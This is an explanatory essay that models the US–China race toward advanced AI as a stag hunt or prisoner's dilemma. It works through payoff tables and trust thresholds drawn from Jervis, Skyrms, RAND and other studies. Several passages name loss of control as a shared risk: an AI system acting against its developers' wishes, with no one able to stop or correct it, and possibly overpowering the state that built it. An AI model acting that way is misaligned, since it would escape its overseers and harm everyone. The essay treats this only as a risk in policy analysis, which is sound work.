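# AI Racing and Restraint as a Coordination Problem: How Expectations Decide the Outcome

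## Stag hunts, security dilemmas and how expectations choose an outcome

An AI race is a competition between states, or between companies within them, to build the most capable AI before a rival does. Racing here means pursuing that goal as fast as possible and accepting less safety work than one would choose without a rival. Restraint means pausing development for a time, slowing it, or setting a limit on capability or computing power.

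The main players are the United States and China. Companies do most of the building, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, but governments can speed them up or hold them back through money, law, permits and export rules on chips. The basic theory treats each country as one player with one set of preferences, a large simplification that makes the central difficulty easier to see. If each government would like both to hold back but would hate to hold back alone, what it should do depends on what it expects the other to do. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, has a standard model of this situation called the stag hunt.

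### The hunters

Jean-Jacques Rousseau told the story of the stag hunt in passing in his *Discourse on Inequality* (1755). Early humans, he wrote, sometimes joined forces for as long as they shared a need. Men hunting a deer understood that each had to stay at his post. But if a hare ran within reach of one of them, he chased it, and once he had caught it he cared little about what his companions had lost. Rousseau wanted to show how little such people looked ahead (they "did not even dream about tomorrow"), and nobody in his version worries about what the others will do.

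Modern retellings of the stag hunt added mistrust. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, two hunters set out after a stag and lose track of each other. Each must decide alone whether to keep hunting the stag or take a hare, which she can catch without help. Each prefers half the stag to a whole hare, but a hunter who keeps after the stag when her partner has given up gets nothing. These hunters can fail even if they are neither short-sighted nor greedy, because neither knows what the other has chosen.

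Political scientists adopted this second version. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied it to arms policy. A state's first choice is that all disarm, its second that it stays armed while others disarm, its third an arms competition with a high risk of war, and its last that it disarms while others stay armed. All the states share this ranking, so they all most want everyone to disarm, but they may still fail to reach that outcome.

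### The game and its neighbours

Two players each choose to restrain or to race, without seeing the other's choice. Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff for each player, a number for how good the outcome is given everything that player cares about.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Player restrains | R | S |
| Player races | T | P |

The letters R, S, T and P come from the prisoner's dilemma and stand for reward, sucker's payoff, temptation and punishment. The game is a stag hunt, also known as an assurance game or trust dilemma, when restraint is the better reply to restraint (R > T), racing is the better reply to racing (P > S), and both players prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing (R > P).

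In the prisoner's dilemma, the police hold two suspects and can prove only a minor charge. If both keep quiet, both get a light sentence (R). If only one talks, the talker goes free (T) and the other gets a very heavy sentence (S). If both talk, both get a moderate sentence (P). Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, gives each suspect's order of preference as T > R > P > S. Each suspect does better by talking whatever the other does, so both talk, and both end up worse off than if they had kept quiet. Swapping T and R in this order gives the stag hunt. Bruns (2018), in *From Tragedy to Win-win*, treats such swaps as a guide for policy. A change that reorders the outcomes can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, and a further change can turn the stag hunt into a game in which the players' interests fully agree.

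The remaining three games are chicken, deadlock and harmony. In chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve; a collision is the worst result for both. In deadlock, at least one side prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint (P > R), so no bargain can leave both better off than racing. In harmony, a player would rather restrain alone than race alone (S > T), and nobody needs an agreement.

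| Game | Usual order of payoffs | Better reply to restraint | Better reply to racing | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | R > T > P > S | Restrain | Race | Both restrain, or both race |
| Prisoner's dilemma | T > R > P > S | Race | Race | Both race |
| Chicken | T > R > S > P | Race | Restrain | One races, the other restrains |
| Deadlock | T > P > R > S | Race | Race | Both race |
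| Harmony | R > S > T > P | Restrain | Restrain | Both restrain |

The last column lists equilibria. An equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by changing its own choice alone. In the stag hunt, if both sides restrain, one that switched to racing would get T instead of R, which is worse. If both race, one that switched to restraint would get S instead of P, which is also worse. If one restrains and the other races, either would gain by switching. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, one good and one bad. In a third equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent, but the slightest shift in those odds gives the other side a reason to settle on one choice. Skyrms (2001) argues in *The Stag Hunt* that the prisoner's dilemma sets individual rationality against mutual benefit, while in the stag hunt the rational choice depends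 on what a player believes about the other.

Two states that are racing could be in a prisoner's dilemma, a deadlock, or a stag hunt that has settled on its worse equilibrium, and an observer cannot tell which from the race alone. Wagner argued in *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* (1983) that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate models of international conflict. Drawing on Wagner, Oye advised observers of a conflict to suspect deadlock first, and only then to ask why the parties failed to act on a common interest. Anyone who calls a real competition a stag hunt therefore needs to show that its payoffs are those of a stag hunt.

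Governments sometimes rank outcomes in this way, though not always completely. Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage at considerable cost. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would still have been spent. The memorandum favoured building. It omitted the case in which neither side built, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. With R missing from the table, building looks best in every remaining case.

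States also meet more than once, which can change the game. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with R = 3, S = 1, T = 4 and P = 2, and supposes that after each round there is a probability of 0.6 that another follows. Players can defect (the counterpart of racing) in every round, or they can cooperate until the other side defects and then defect for good. Two players who start by cooperating earn 7.5 each on average over the whole run. A constant defector who meets one of them earns 7 and leaves the other with 4, and two constant defectors earn 5 each. A single choice between these two policies is therefore a stag hunt, with R = 7.5, T = 7, P = 5 and S = 4. The players still need trust, but cooperation has become an equilibrium. With these payoffs, cooperation is no longer an equilibrium if the chance of another round drops below a half, so the argument is weak for a race that one side could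 win once and for all.

### The trust threshold

How much trust does restraint require? Let p be the probability, in a player's own estimate, that the rival will restrain. Restraint then has an expected payoff of pR + (1 − p)S, and racing one of pT + (1 − p)P. Restraint is the better choice when

p(R − T) > (1 − p)(P − S).

On the left is the loss from racing against a rival who restrains, multiplied by the chance that the rival does so. On the right is the loss from restraining against a rival who races, multiplied by the chance of that. Setting the two sides equal and solving for p gives the trust threshold, the lowest probability of the rival's restraint at which restraint is worth choosing:

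p* = (P − S) / ((R − T) + (P − S)).

If R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, the threshold is 1 / (8 + 1), or 1/9. At that value restraint and racing both have an expected payoff of 10/9, and above it restraint has the higher expected payoff. A government with these payoffs should restrain even if it thinks there is an 85 per cent chance that its rival will race.

If only S changes, so that restraining alone is a catastrophe worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold becomes 11 / (8 + 11), about 58 per cent. Mutual restraint is as attractive as before, and both players still rank the outcomes in the same order, but a government that sees a 50 per cent chance that its rival will restrain should now race. Jervis makes the point with a starving hunter. If missing a meal means death, the hunter may go for the rabbit even though he prefers venison and trusts his companions a good deal. Jervis finds the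 same consideration in the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, which in the terms used here was a disagreement about S. Opponents of a crash programme thought the country had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would almost certainly be catastrophic.

The other payoffs move the threshold too. With the original numbers but T raised from 2 to 9, so that winning the race alone is almost as good as mutual restraint, p* rises from 1/9 to 1/2. If T rises to 11, there is no threshold, because racing is better by exactly 1 at every value of p and the game has become a prisoner's dilemma. Lowering P, the payoff from mutual racing, from 1 to 0.5 reduces the original threshold to 1/17, because a player who restrains alone then loses less by comparison. Jervis makes the same points without algebra. He lists conditions that make cooperation more likely: larger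 gains from mutual cooperation, smaller losses from being exploited, smaller gains from exploiting others, higher costs when cooperation fails, and a stronger expectation that the other side will cooperate.

Oye holds that when a game is played only once, the order of the payoffs matters in theory, but not their size. This is true of the prisoner's dilemma, where the order alone makes racing the better choice. In a stag hunt, the order establishes only that a threshold exists, and the sizes determine whether it is 11 per cent or 58 per cent.

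### Why players may miss the better equilibrium

Game theorists compare equilibria by payoff dominance and risk dominance. One equilibrium is payoff-dominant over another if every player is better off in it, and in a stag hunt this is always mutual restraint. Risk dominance is about which choice is safer if a player guesses wrong about the rival. In a symmetric two-player game, where both sides face the same payoffs, the risk-dominant choice is the one that does better on average when the rival is equally likely to race or show restraint. Restraint is therefore risk-dominant when p* is below one half, and racing is risk-dominant when it is above.

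With the first set of numbers above, restraint passes both tests. Skyrms gives a case in which the tests conflict. A hunter who hunts hare gets 3 whatever the other hunter does. If both hunt stag, each gets 4, but a hunter who hunts stag alone gets nothing, so the threshold is 3/4. A hunter who has no idea what the other will do, and so treats both choices as equally likely, expects 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. He therefore hunts hare, although both would do better hunting stag together.

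Theorists have not settled which of the two criteria should guide rational players. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, who defined both, at first gave priority to payoff dominance, but Harsanyi later gave it to risk dominance. *Equilibrium Selection in Stag Hunt Games* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1991) compares the equilibria that several rival theories select in stag hunts with any number of players, who each choose between a safe strategy and a risky one that pays more as more players choose it.

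Skyrms also considers players who drift towards whatever has worked well instead of reasoning their way to a choice. If nearly everyone hunts hare, a lone stag hunter does badly and the population returns to hunting hare. Small random mistakes will eventually shift the population to hunting stag and back again, but when mistakes are rare it spends almost all its time hunting hare. Stag hunting becomes more likely when hunters can choose their partners, because stag hunters then find one another and others copy their success. This is little help to two rival powers, because neither can choose a different rival.

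Players who do reason will switch from hare to stag only if each changes its belief about what the other will do, and Skyrms observes that the usual theory of rational choice does not explain how or why that change would happen. So in a model, both players can stay in the bad equilibrium even though they know of the good one and prefer it.

### The security dilemma

The security dilemma, a related idea from international relations, describes one way in which beliefs go wrong. John Herz's *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) named the problem: groups with no authority above them gather power to be safe from attack, which makes other groups less safe, and those groups prepare for the worst in turn. Jervis's shorter definition, the usual one, is that many of the means by which a state tries to increase its own security decrease the security of others. He counts this as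 an additional difficulty that states face but the hunters in a stag hunt do not, since a man who catches a hare spoils the hunt but does not threaten his companions' lives. His account of how the resulting fears reinforce each other builds on this definition.

### What advanced AI does to the payoffs

The stakes of an AI race differ from those of a railway partly because of the possibility of artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all cognitive tasks. ASI need not exist to affect policy today, because governments act on what they expect. If ASI would give the first state to command it a lasting military and economic lead, that prospect raises T, the payoff of racing alone, and lowers S, the payoff of restraining while the rival races.

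The other possibility is loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' wishes and no one can stop or correct it. Racing makes this more likely because racers do less safety work. Loss of control would harm the state that built the system along with everyone else, so the risk lowers T as well as P. It also lowers S, because a state that holds back is still exposed to what its rival builds. AI competition is a stag hunt only if R is greater than T, which depends largely on how likely loss of control is and how much a lead in ASI would be worth to a state that kept control of it.

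## When the payoffs of an AI race make it a stag hunt

Many people who want the United States to be the first to build ASI describe the competition as a prisoner's dilemma. They argue that America cannot safely stop if China keeps going, and can win if China stops, so it should race either way. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based his 2024 case for racing on the claim that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts this claim for the sake of argument and concludes from it that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt.

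### The case for racing, turned around

In Katzke and Futerman's account, the case for racing depends on two assumptions. The first is that ASI gives the state that builds it a decisive military advantage, which requires a jump in capability so sudden and large that it defeats even a rival's nuclear deterrent. If the gains came gradually, other states could keep up or step in. The second is that states understand this and put their own survival first. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either assumption, but argue that anyone who holds both should also expect serious risks of war, loss of control and the end of democracy at home.

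War becomes likely because a nuclear power that is about to lose its deterrent has a reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories before the project succeeds. It might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the conflict small. The leader cannot count on its rivals' ignorance for protection, because rivals that are racing already know what is at stake and a project of that size is hard to hide. Rivals would not attack if they thought they could still win, but then they would be close behind, and the leader would have no time to spare for safety work. Better security would stop rivals from keeping pace by stealing the leader's research, but it would also give them more reason to attack.

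Loss of control is more dangerous under the same assumptions, because an AI that could overpower a great power's armed forces could also overpower the state that built it. It is also more likely, because a decisive lead requires capabilities to grow very fast, which leaves little time to develop and test methods of control. Katzke and Futerman do not say how likely loss of control is in absolute terms.

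Finally, the few people in charge of an ASI would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens as well as over foreign armies, so the United States could lose its democracy even if it won the race. This is probably the weakest deterrent, since the people who would gain that power may be the ones who decide whether to race.

If these dangers are large enough, both governments would rather that nobody built ASI, and each will hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. In this argument, restraint means that states give up ASI projects but continue other AI development.

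Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with a payoff table that contains a slip. Each side gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Where the row player cooperates and the column player defects, the table prints "2,0". The row player's payoff usually comes first, so the cooperator would get 2 and the defector 0. Cooperation would then be the better choice whatever the other side did, which would make the game harmony rather than a trust dilemma. The table fits the argument only if the column player's payoff comes first, which gives R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0, with a trust threshold of 1/9.

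Katzke and Futerman's worked example requires far more trust than their table does. The United States is on the verge of building ASI and sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build ASI instead, which it considers as disastrous as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. They conclude that a state concerned with its survival will build. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back only if it puts the chance that China will build ASI below 10 per cent, so the trust threshold is 90 per cent. The game is still a stag hunt, because a government that was sure of China's restraint would have no reason to run the 10 per cent risk.

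The two thresholds differ mainly because of S, the payoff from restraining alone. In the table, restraining alone is only slightly worse than mutual racing, while in the example it is as bad as extinction. This weakens the paper's claim that checks on a rival's compliance could be far from perfect because mutual restraint is so much better than mutual racing. A large gap between R and P does not lower the threshold much if S is also very low.

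The example also assumes that winning safely is no better than the status quo. This assumption follows from defensive realism, the theory that states seek security rather than domination. It means that any risk of losing control makes R greater than T. Only a larger risk will deter a government that expects large gains from winning.

### How much danger is enough

A small model can include those gains. Two states each choose whether to build ASI, so restraint here means stopping short of it altogether. If neither builds, each gets 0. Otherwise there is a probability q that the first ASI escapes control, and then both states get D, a large negative number. If its builder keeps control, the builder gets W and the other state gets L. When both build, each has an even chance of being first. Only the first ASI matters, because it can stop any later one. The four payoffs are:

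R = 0

T = (1 − q)W + qD

S = (1 − q)L + qD

P = (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD

Racing is the better reply to racing (P > S) whenever winning is better than losing. Restraint is the better reply to restraint (R > T) when the expected loss from catastrophe, q|D|, exceeds the expected gain from a safe win, (1 − q)W. Rearranging gives

q > W / (W + |D|).

The last requirement, R > P, then follows because P is lower than T. So the game is a stag hunt if R > T and a prisoner's dilemma if T > R. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game is a stag hunt once q exceeds 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, q need only exceed 1 per cent, and if the two are equally large, q must exceed 50 per cent.

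The ratio of |D| to W is therefore as important as the probability of disaster, and people can disagree about it. Extinction would destroy everything a government exists to protect, which suggests a high ratio. But an elderly leader who expects ASI to cure ageing, or someone who thinks the winner will shape the whole human future, may care about winning almost as much as about avoiding disaster.

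L does not appear in the inequality because R and T are the payoffs when the rival holds back, and a state cannot lose to a rival that builds nothing. So the fear of losing, which advocates of racing most often appeal to, cannot turn this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. L affects which game the states are in only when losing is less bad than winning is good and q is very small. Mutual racing can then be better than mutual restraint, which makes the game a deadlock. With |D| = 9W and L = −W/2, this happens when q is below about 2.7 per cent.

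Fear of losing does raise the amount of trust that restraint requires. If losing is exactly as bad as winning is good (L = −W), putting the four payoffs into the formula for the trust threshold gives

p* = (1 − q)W / (q|D|).

The table gives the threshold for |D| = 9W, first with L = −W and then with losing three times as bad.

| Chance of catastrophe (q) | p* if L = −W | p* if L = −3W |
|---|---|---|
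| 5% | None (prisoner's dilemma) | None (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 12% | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 15% | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| 20% | 0.44 | 0.62 |
| 30% | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.11 | 0.20 |

When q is just above 10 per cent, the game is a stag hunt, but almost any doubt that the rival will restrain is a reason to race. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when q passes about 18 per cent if L = −W, or about 25 per cent if L = −3W. Above that threshold, a government that thinks its rival as likely to restrain as to race should restrain. At q = 20 per cent, such a government should therefore restrain if L = −W and race if L = −3W.

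The assumption that only the first ASI matters is a strong one. Suppose instead that both states finish their systems and that each system has an independent 20 per cent chance of escaping control, so the chance that at least one escapes is 36 per cent. With L = −W, mutual racing is worth −3.24W and restraining alone −2.6W, so restraint is the better reply even to a rival that races, as in a harmony game. With L = −3W, mutual racing is worth −3.88W and restraining alone −4.2W, so racing is again the better reply to racing. In this version of the model, fear of losing can determine which game the states are playing.

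### A leader and a laggard

The small model gives both states the same chance of winning. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop that assumption. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap between the leader and the laggard;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 (the loser does as well as the winner) to 1 (the loser gets nothing);
- the cost of uncontrolled ASI, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win;
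- technological uncertainty, which they describe as doubt about whether and how anyone can build ASI.

Two states each choose to pause or race. Pausing removes all risk of catastrophe, while racing carries a 15 per cent risk but gives a better chance of winning. Roussel and colleagues define a pause as a temporary halt for safety, but in their formulas one state still reaches ASI when both pause. Restraint in this model is therefore closer to a slowdown than a ban. For the same reason, their uncertainty variable in practice measures how much luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

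The 15 per cent estimate is based on surveys of AI researchers. Median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5 per cent, but in data from more than 2,700 researchers, between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of some catastrophic outcome. No survey measured the 15 per cent directly, so it is a judgement about the size of the risk.

The model produces four "worlds" with different stable outcomes. In Safe Harmony, both states pause. In Preemption, which includes the prisoner's dilemma, both race. In Trust, which is the stag hunt, two outcomes are stable, one where both pause and one where both race. In Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races.

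The formulas in the paper's appendix show how these worlds arise. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (0.1 on the paper's scale), racing against a pausing rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent. If losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, each state races whatever the other does. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each does best to match the other, which is the Trust world. Above 8.9 times, each pauses even if the other races.

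The lower of these limits falls by roughly half, to 0.8, if the loser keeps 30 per cent of the prize or if the uncertainty doubles. Cutting the risk of racing from 15 to 5 per cent raises that limit to 2.9, although racing also adds less speed in that case. With a different risk estimate there would still be four worlds, but the borders between them would move considerably.

Subversion appears when one state is well ahead. Suppose that losing control is 2.5 times as bad as a safe win is good, which puts two equal states in Trust. Suppose also that one state leads and has an 88 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice. If the leader pauses, the laggard has a 12 per cent chance of winning by pausing too and a 38 per cent chance by racing, which is enough to justify the risk. The leader will probably win anyway and has more to lose from an accident, so it does better by pausing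 even though it knows that the laggard will race. Neither side's choice depends on trust, so reassuring the laggard would achieve nothing. It already knows that the leader will pause. It would stop racing only if it thought losing control was more than about 3.6 times as bad as a safe win is good, or if the gap or the prize became smaller.

In Subversion, a leader with a large enough advantage should pause even though the laggard refuses to stop. This is a problem for the usual American argument for racing, that the United States cannot stop because China will not.

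Roussel and colleagues think the room for a moratorium is limited but growing as concern about AI rises. *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay by the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven based on their paper, points to current investment and competitive rhetoric as signs that the major powers still expect racing to do them more good than harm. That inference is weak, because two states in Trust would invest just as heavily and talk the same way if each expected the other to race.

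### When the two states see different risks

Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control as an objective quantity and leave differing beliefs about it to future work. But governments may disagree widely about the danger, and the small model shows what happens if they do.

If |D| is still 9W and L is still −W, but one government estimates q at 20 per cent and the other at 5 per cent, only the first has the payoffs of a stag hunt. The second gains 0.5W by racing alone, so it races whatever it expects the first to do. If the first knows this, it races too, because it does better by racing than by holding back while the second races, and so the only equilibrium is for both to race.

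The second government would still prefer mutual restraint, worth 0, to mutual racing, which it values at −0.45W. Both could therefore gain from an agreement, but the less worried side would break it unless something else deterred cheating.

Mutual restraint is stable without enforcement only if both governments' estimates are above 10 per cent. Estimates of 5 and 45 per cent still produce a race, even though their average is 25. If the estimates are 15 and 30 per cent, both governments are in a stag hunt, but the less worried one needs to be 63 per cent confident of the other's restraint, while the more worried one needs to be only 26 per cent confident. An effort to build trust would mainly have to persuade the less worried government.

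The states may also disagree about whose AI is more dangerous. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) uses the term "saviour premium" for the extra gain a state sees in going first when it thinks its safety work is better than its rival's. This belief also makes restraint harder in the small model. Suppose a government puts the risk at 12 per cent for its own ASI and 20 per cent for its rival's. Its trust threshold is then 86 per cent, compared with 44 per cent if it put both risks at 20 per cent. If it puts its own risk below 10 per cent, it races whatever the rival does. Both governments can believe their own AI is safer, although at least one of them must be wrong.

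### The case for a prisoner's dilemma

Ordinary arms races are often prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose a bomb costs 1 to build, and a state that has the only one can take 2 from its rival. Then a state gets T = 1 if it alone builds, R = 0 if neither builds, P = −1 if both build and S = −2 if only its rival builds, so each state does better by building, whatever the other does. *The Selfish Moratorium* argues that ASI may be different because losing control of it would harm both sides. Calling the ASI race a prisoner's dilemma assumes that the value of supremacy outweighs this shared danger.

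*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research organisation RAND, is the fullest treatment of that comparison. It models a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can substitute for human thinking in most or all tasks of economic or military importance. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk, so restraint means choosing the baseline pace. One of them is certain to develop AGI. The first to do so gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c.

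A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) from its better chance of being first, but loses c. If the gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, the game has the payoffs of a stag hunt, and Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game. For example, if A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, the gain is 2. With c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs T = 7, R = 6, P = 5 and S = 3. With c = 3, it is a stag hunt with payoffs R = 6, T = 5, P = 3 and S = 1.

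In the stag hunt, the trust threshold is the gain divided by the cost, or 2/3 in this example. Restraint becomes risk-dominant only when the cost is more than twice the gain. Even if governments agree that the danger outweighs the prize, each will still need to be very confident that the other will show restraint when the margin is narrow.

Despite the paper's title, Abraham and colleagues do not claim to have shown that the real race is a prisoner's dilemma, and they do not estimate its payoffs. In their prisoner's dilemma, when c is small, a country does better by accelerating even if its rival is certain to hold back, so the result does not depend on assuming that the rival will race. It depends on the judgement that the benefit of being first outweighs the harm from the shared danger.

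The race persists in their stag hunt because of a different assumption, that one accelerating country imposes the full cost c on both. Once a rival has accelerated, joining in adds no danger, so a country in every version of their model wants to accelerate if it believes its rival will. Abraham and colleagues list this assumption among those that later work might change. In the example with a gain of 2 and c = 3, if the cost rose to 6 when both accelerated, a country would do better to keep to the baseline even against a rival that accelerated.

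They also let the countries choose repeatedly, with some chance in each round that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then the countries earn smaller returns on their investment, and these returns can sustain restraint even when the final prize alone would produce a prisoner's dilemma. With c = 1 and a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, two countries that each stick to one policy will both keep to the baseline if it earns at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, the baseline must earn at least 1 more per round. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain the closer AGI seems. It is harder still if acceleration brings the higher returns before AGI arrives, as a government hoping for rapid growth might expect.

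Another RAND author, Root (2026), is more pessimistic about repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation would bring the most economic growth but mutual sabotage is the dominant equilibrium. Adding repeated play makes competition worse, as does adding "wonder weapons" from AGI breakthroughs or the possibility of a preemptive strike. Conditions for cooperation may appear only when Root includes existential risks that accumulate over time. Both RAND papers thus find the possible way out of the prisoner's dilemma in the harm that a disaster would do to both countries.

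### If the rival is already racing

Tan disputes exactly this point. In his model, a shared disaster does not restrain anyone, however large it is. The model describes the end of a race to AGI, when a state must decide whether to deploy its system before the other does. In its strictest form the winner takes everything. With W for the value of a safe win, q for the chance of catastrophe, |D| for its cost and I for the investment that the leader must make, the payoffs are:

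Leader: (1 − q)W − q|D| − I

Follower: −q|D|

The follower suffers the catastrophe just as the leader does, even though it deployed nothing. The term q|D| therefore appears in both payoffs and cancels, so a state prefers leading to following when W > I/(1 − q), however large the disaster would be. Tan notes that nuclear deterrence works differently because a state that refrains from a first strike expects to survive. The cost of war then appears on only one side of the comparison, so it discourages attack.

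The disaster still affects whether deployment is worthwhile in itself, since the leader expects a positive payoff only if W exceeds (I + q|D|)/(1 − q). Between the two limits is what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state expects to lose by deploying but does so anyway because it expects to lose more if its rival goes first. With I = 1, q = 20 per cent and |D| = 10, the region runs from W = 1.25 to W = 3.75. If |D| rises to 100, it runs from 1.25 to 26.25. A worse disaster therefore widens the range of W over which rational states deploy at an expected loss.

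Tan's algebra is correct, but it compares only the payoffs from leading (T) and following (S). It omits the payoff when neither state deploys (R), and whether the game is a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma depends on whether R is greater than T.

Including the missing payoff changes the result. Let W = 3 and |D| = 10, which is inside the suicide region. Leading is worth −0.6 and following −2. Suppose each side gets 0 if neither deploys, and has an even chance of leading if both race. Then R = 0, T = −0.6, P = −1.3 and S = −2, which is a stag hunt with a trust threshold of 54 per cent. If |D| rises to 100, the threshold falls to 4 per cent. Under these assumptions, every case in the suicide region is a stag hunt, because leading there is worth less than 0, so R is greater than T, and more than following, so P is greater than S.

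Tan states the assumption that separates the two results. He writes that Abraham and colleagues model the time before a race begins, when countries can still choose, while his own model assumes that the race is under way and that the opponent's acceleration is "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred". Under that assumption, a state that waits can expect only subordination to its rival or a shared catastrophe. A stag hunt predicts the same for a state that sees no chance of its rival holding back, so the disagreement is more about p, the probability of the rival's restraint, than about the payoffs.

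His assumption may still be right. A state that holds back today has to trust its rival again tomorrow, when the prize may be closer, and a game with a single choice leaves this out. Governments that have raced for years may have good reason to put p near zero. But Tan himself describes patent races in which both firms delay, each willing to wait while the other does, so in theory mutual waiting is possible even in an ongoing race.

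The two views imply different effects from a serious but survivable AI accident. Tan expects it to have little effect on the race unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. He expects it to speed up the race if each side believes its own systems are safer than the other's. In the stag hunt, an accident would lower the trust threshold if it persuaded both states that catastrophe would be worse than they had thought, though each would also need to know that the other had drawn the same lesson.

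Tan's two remedies work by treating the leader and the follower differently. One is a deposit that a state or company would forfeit if it deployed an uncertified system. Only the leader would lose this money, so the loss would not cancel out. For private incentives to match the players' joint interests, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each player would suffer in the catastrophe, which Tan accepts is impossible for an existential disaster. The other remedy is to promise the follower part of the prize. With I = 1, q = 20 per cent and |D| = 10, a 40 per cent share would also make private incentives match joint interests.

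He adds that if reliable monitoring let a state confirm that its rival would be unable to deploy for a long time, the state would no longer fear being overtaken, and the size of the catastrophe would again affect its decision. He expects this effect to end as deployment gets close, because a laggard that could see its rival about to win might rush out an unsafe system of its own.

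## How defensive moves are read as aggression

A government judges how likely its rival is to hold back largely by what it sees the rival do, but the same act can have opposite motives. A state that wants to dominate others and a state that fears domination will both build data centres. Jervis's spiral model, set out in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) and developed in his 1978 article, explains how two frightened states can each come to see the other as an aggressor.

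### The spiral

The spiral starts with a state that wants only to keep what it has. It cannot be sure that its rival will stay peaceful, so it arms. The rival sees weapons that could strike it, and arms too. The first state knows that it has no plans to attack and assumes that the rival knows this as well, so it rules out fear as the rival's motive and concludes that the rival must be planning an attack. It builds more weapons, which alarms the rival further, and each round seems to confirm both sides' fears.

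Jervis traces this to two linked failures of empathy. Leaders do not see that their own weapons alarm others, or that others may arm out of fear. During the 1949 Senate hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson said the treaty's only target was armed aggression. Any nation that claimed to be its target, he added, should remember that "the guilty flee when no man pursueth". Anyone who reasons this way will take a Soviet objection to the treaty as an admission of aggressive intent. Leaders who make this mistake also tend to think the expense is the only drawback of arming, so they build more when in doubt.

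States can also arm out of both fear and ambition. Before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, argued that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain closer to Berlin. Jervis considers him partly right. Germany did build its navy against Britain, but the Germans also knew that Britain could seize their colonies and trade in any quarrel, a vulnerability the British often overlooked.

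### The deterrence model

Holding back can be a mistake too. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's book, compares two accounts of how wars start. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes its rival, hoping the rival will behave better, but it behaves worse. In the deterrence model, a state makes concessions to an aggressor with the same hope. The aggressor assumes that its threats produced the concessions, so it threatens again and demands more. When the other state stands firm, the aggressor does not believe that it will hold its position and may continue until war breaks out.

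In an AI race, a government that accepts the spiral model will expect its restraint to calm a frightened rival, while one that accepts the deterrence model will expect the rival to see that restraint as weakness and use the time to pull ahead.

Britain made the second kind of error in the 1930s. Many British leaders thought the First World War had been an avoidable mistake, and their understanding of the security dilemma made them more likely to mistake Hitler for a man with limited and legitimate grievances. Jervis writes that their policy would have suited an insecure Germany that accepted the existing order, but that it helped to destroy Europe.

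Firmness can fail just as badly against a frightened state. Jervis argues in *Psychology and Security* that if conciliation and security guarantees could end the Iranian or North Korean nuclear weapons programme, then sanctions and threats are likely to strengthen the desire for weapons, because they look like proof that the United States is a menace.

According to the handout, concessions are most dangerous when the rival knows it has larger aims than it admits, when its demands are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when its gains make it stronger. The last condition is a serious worry in AI because, if better systems help to build the next ones, a state that holds back alone may let its rival become strong enough to pursue aims it did not have before.

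### Telling fear from ambition

The most direct way for a state to test whether a rival is frightened or aggressive is to hold back and watch what the rival does. A frightened rival should also hold back, while an aggressor should take advantage. But the test is dangerous because it exposes the state to the loss it fears.

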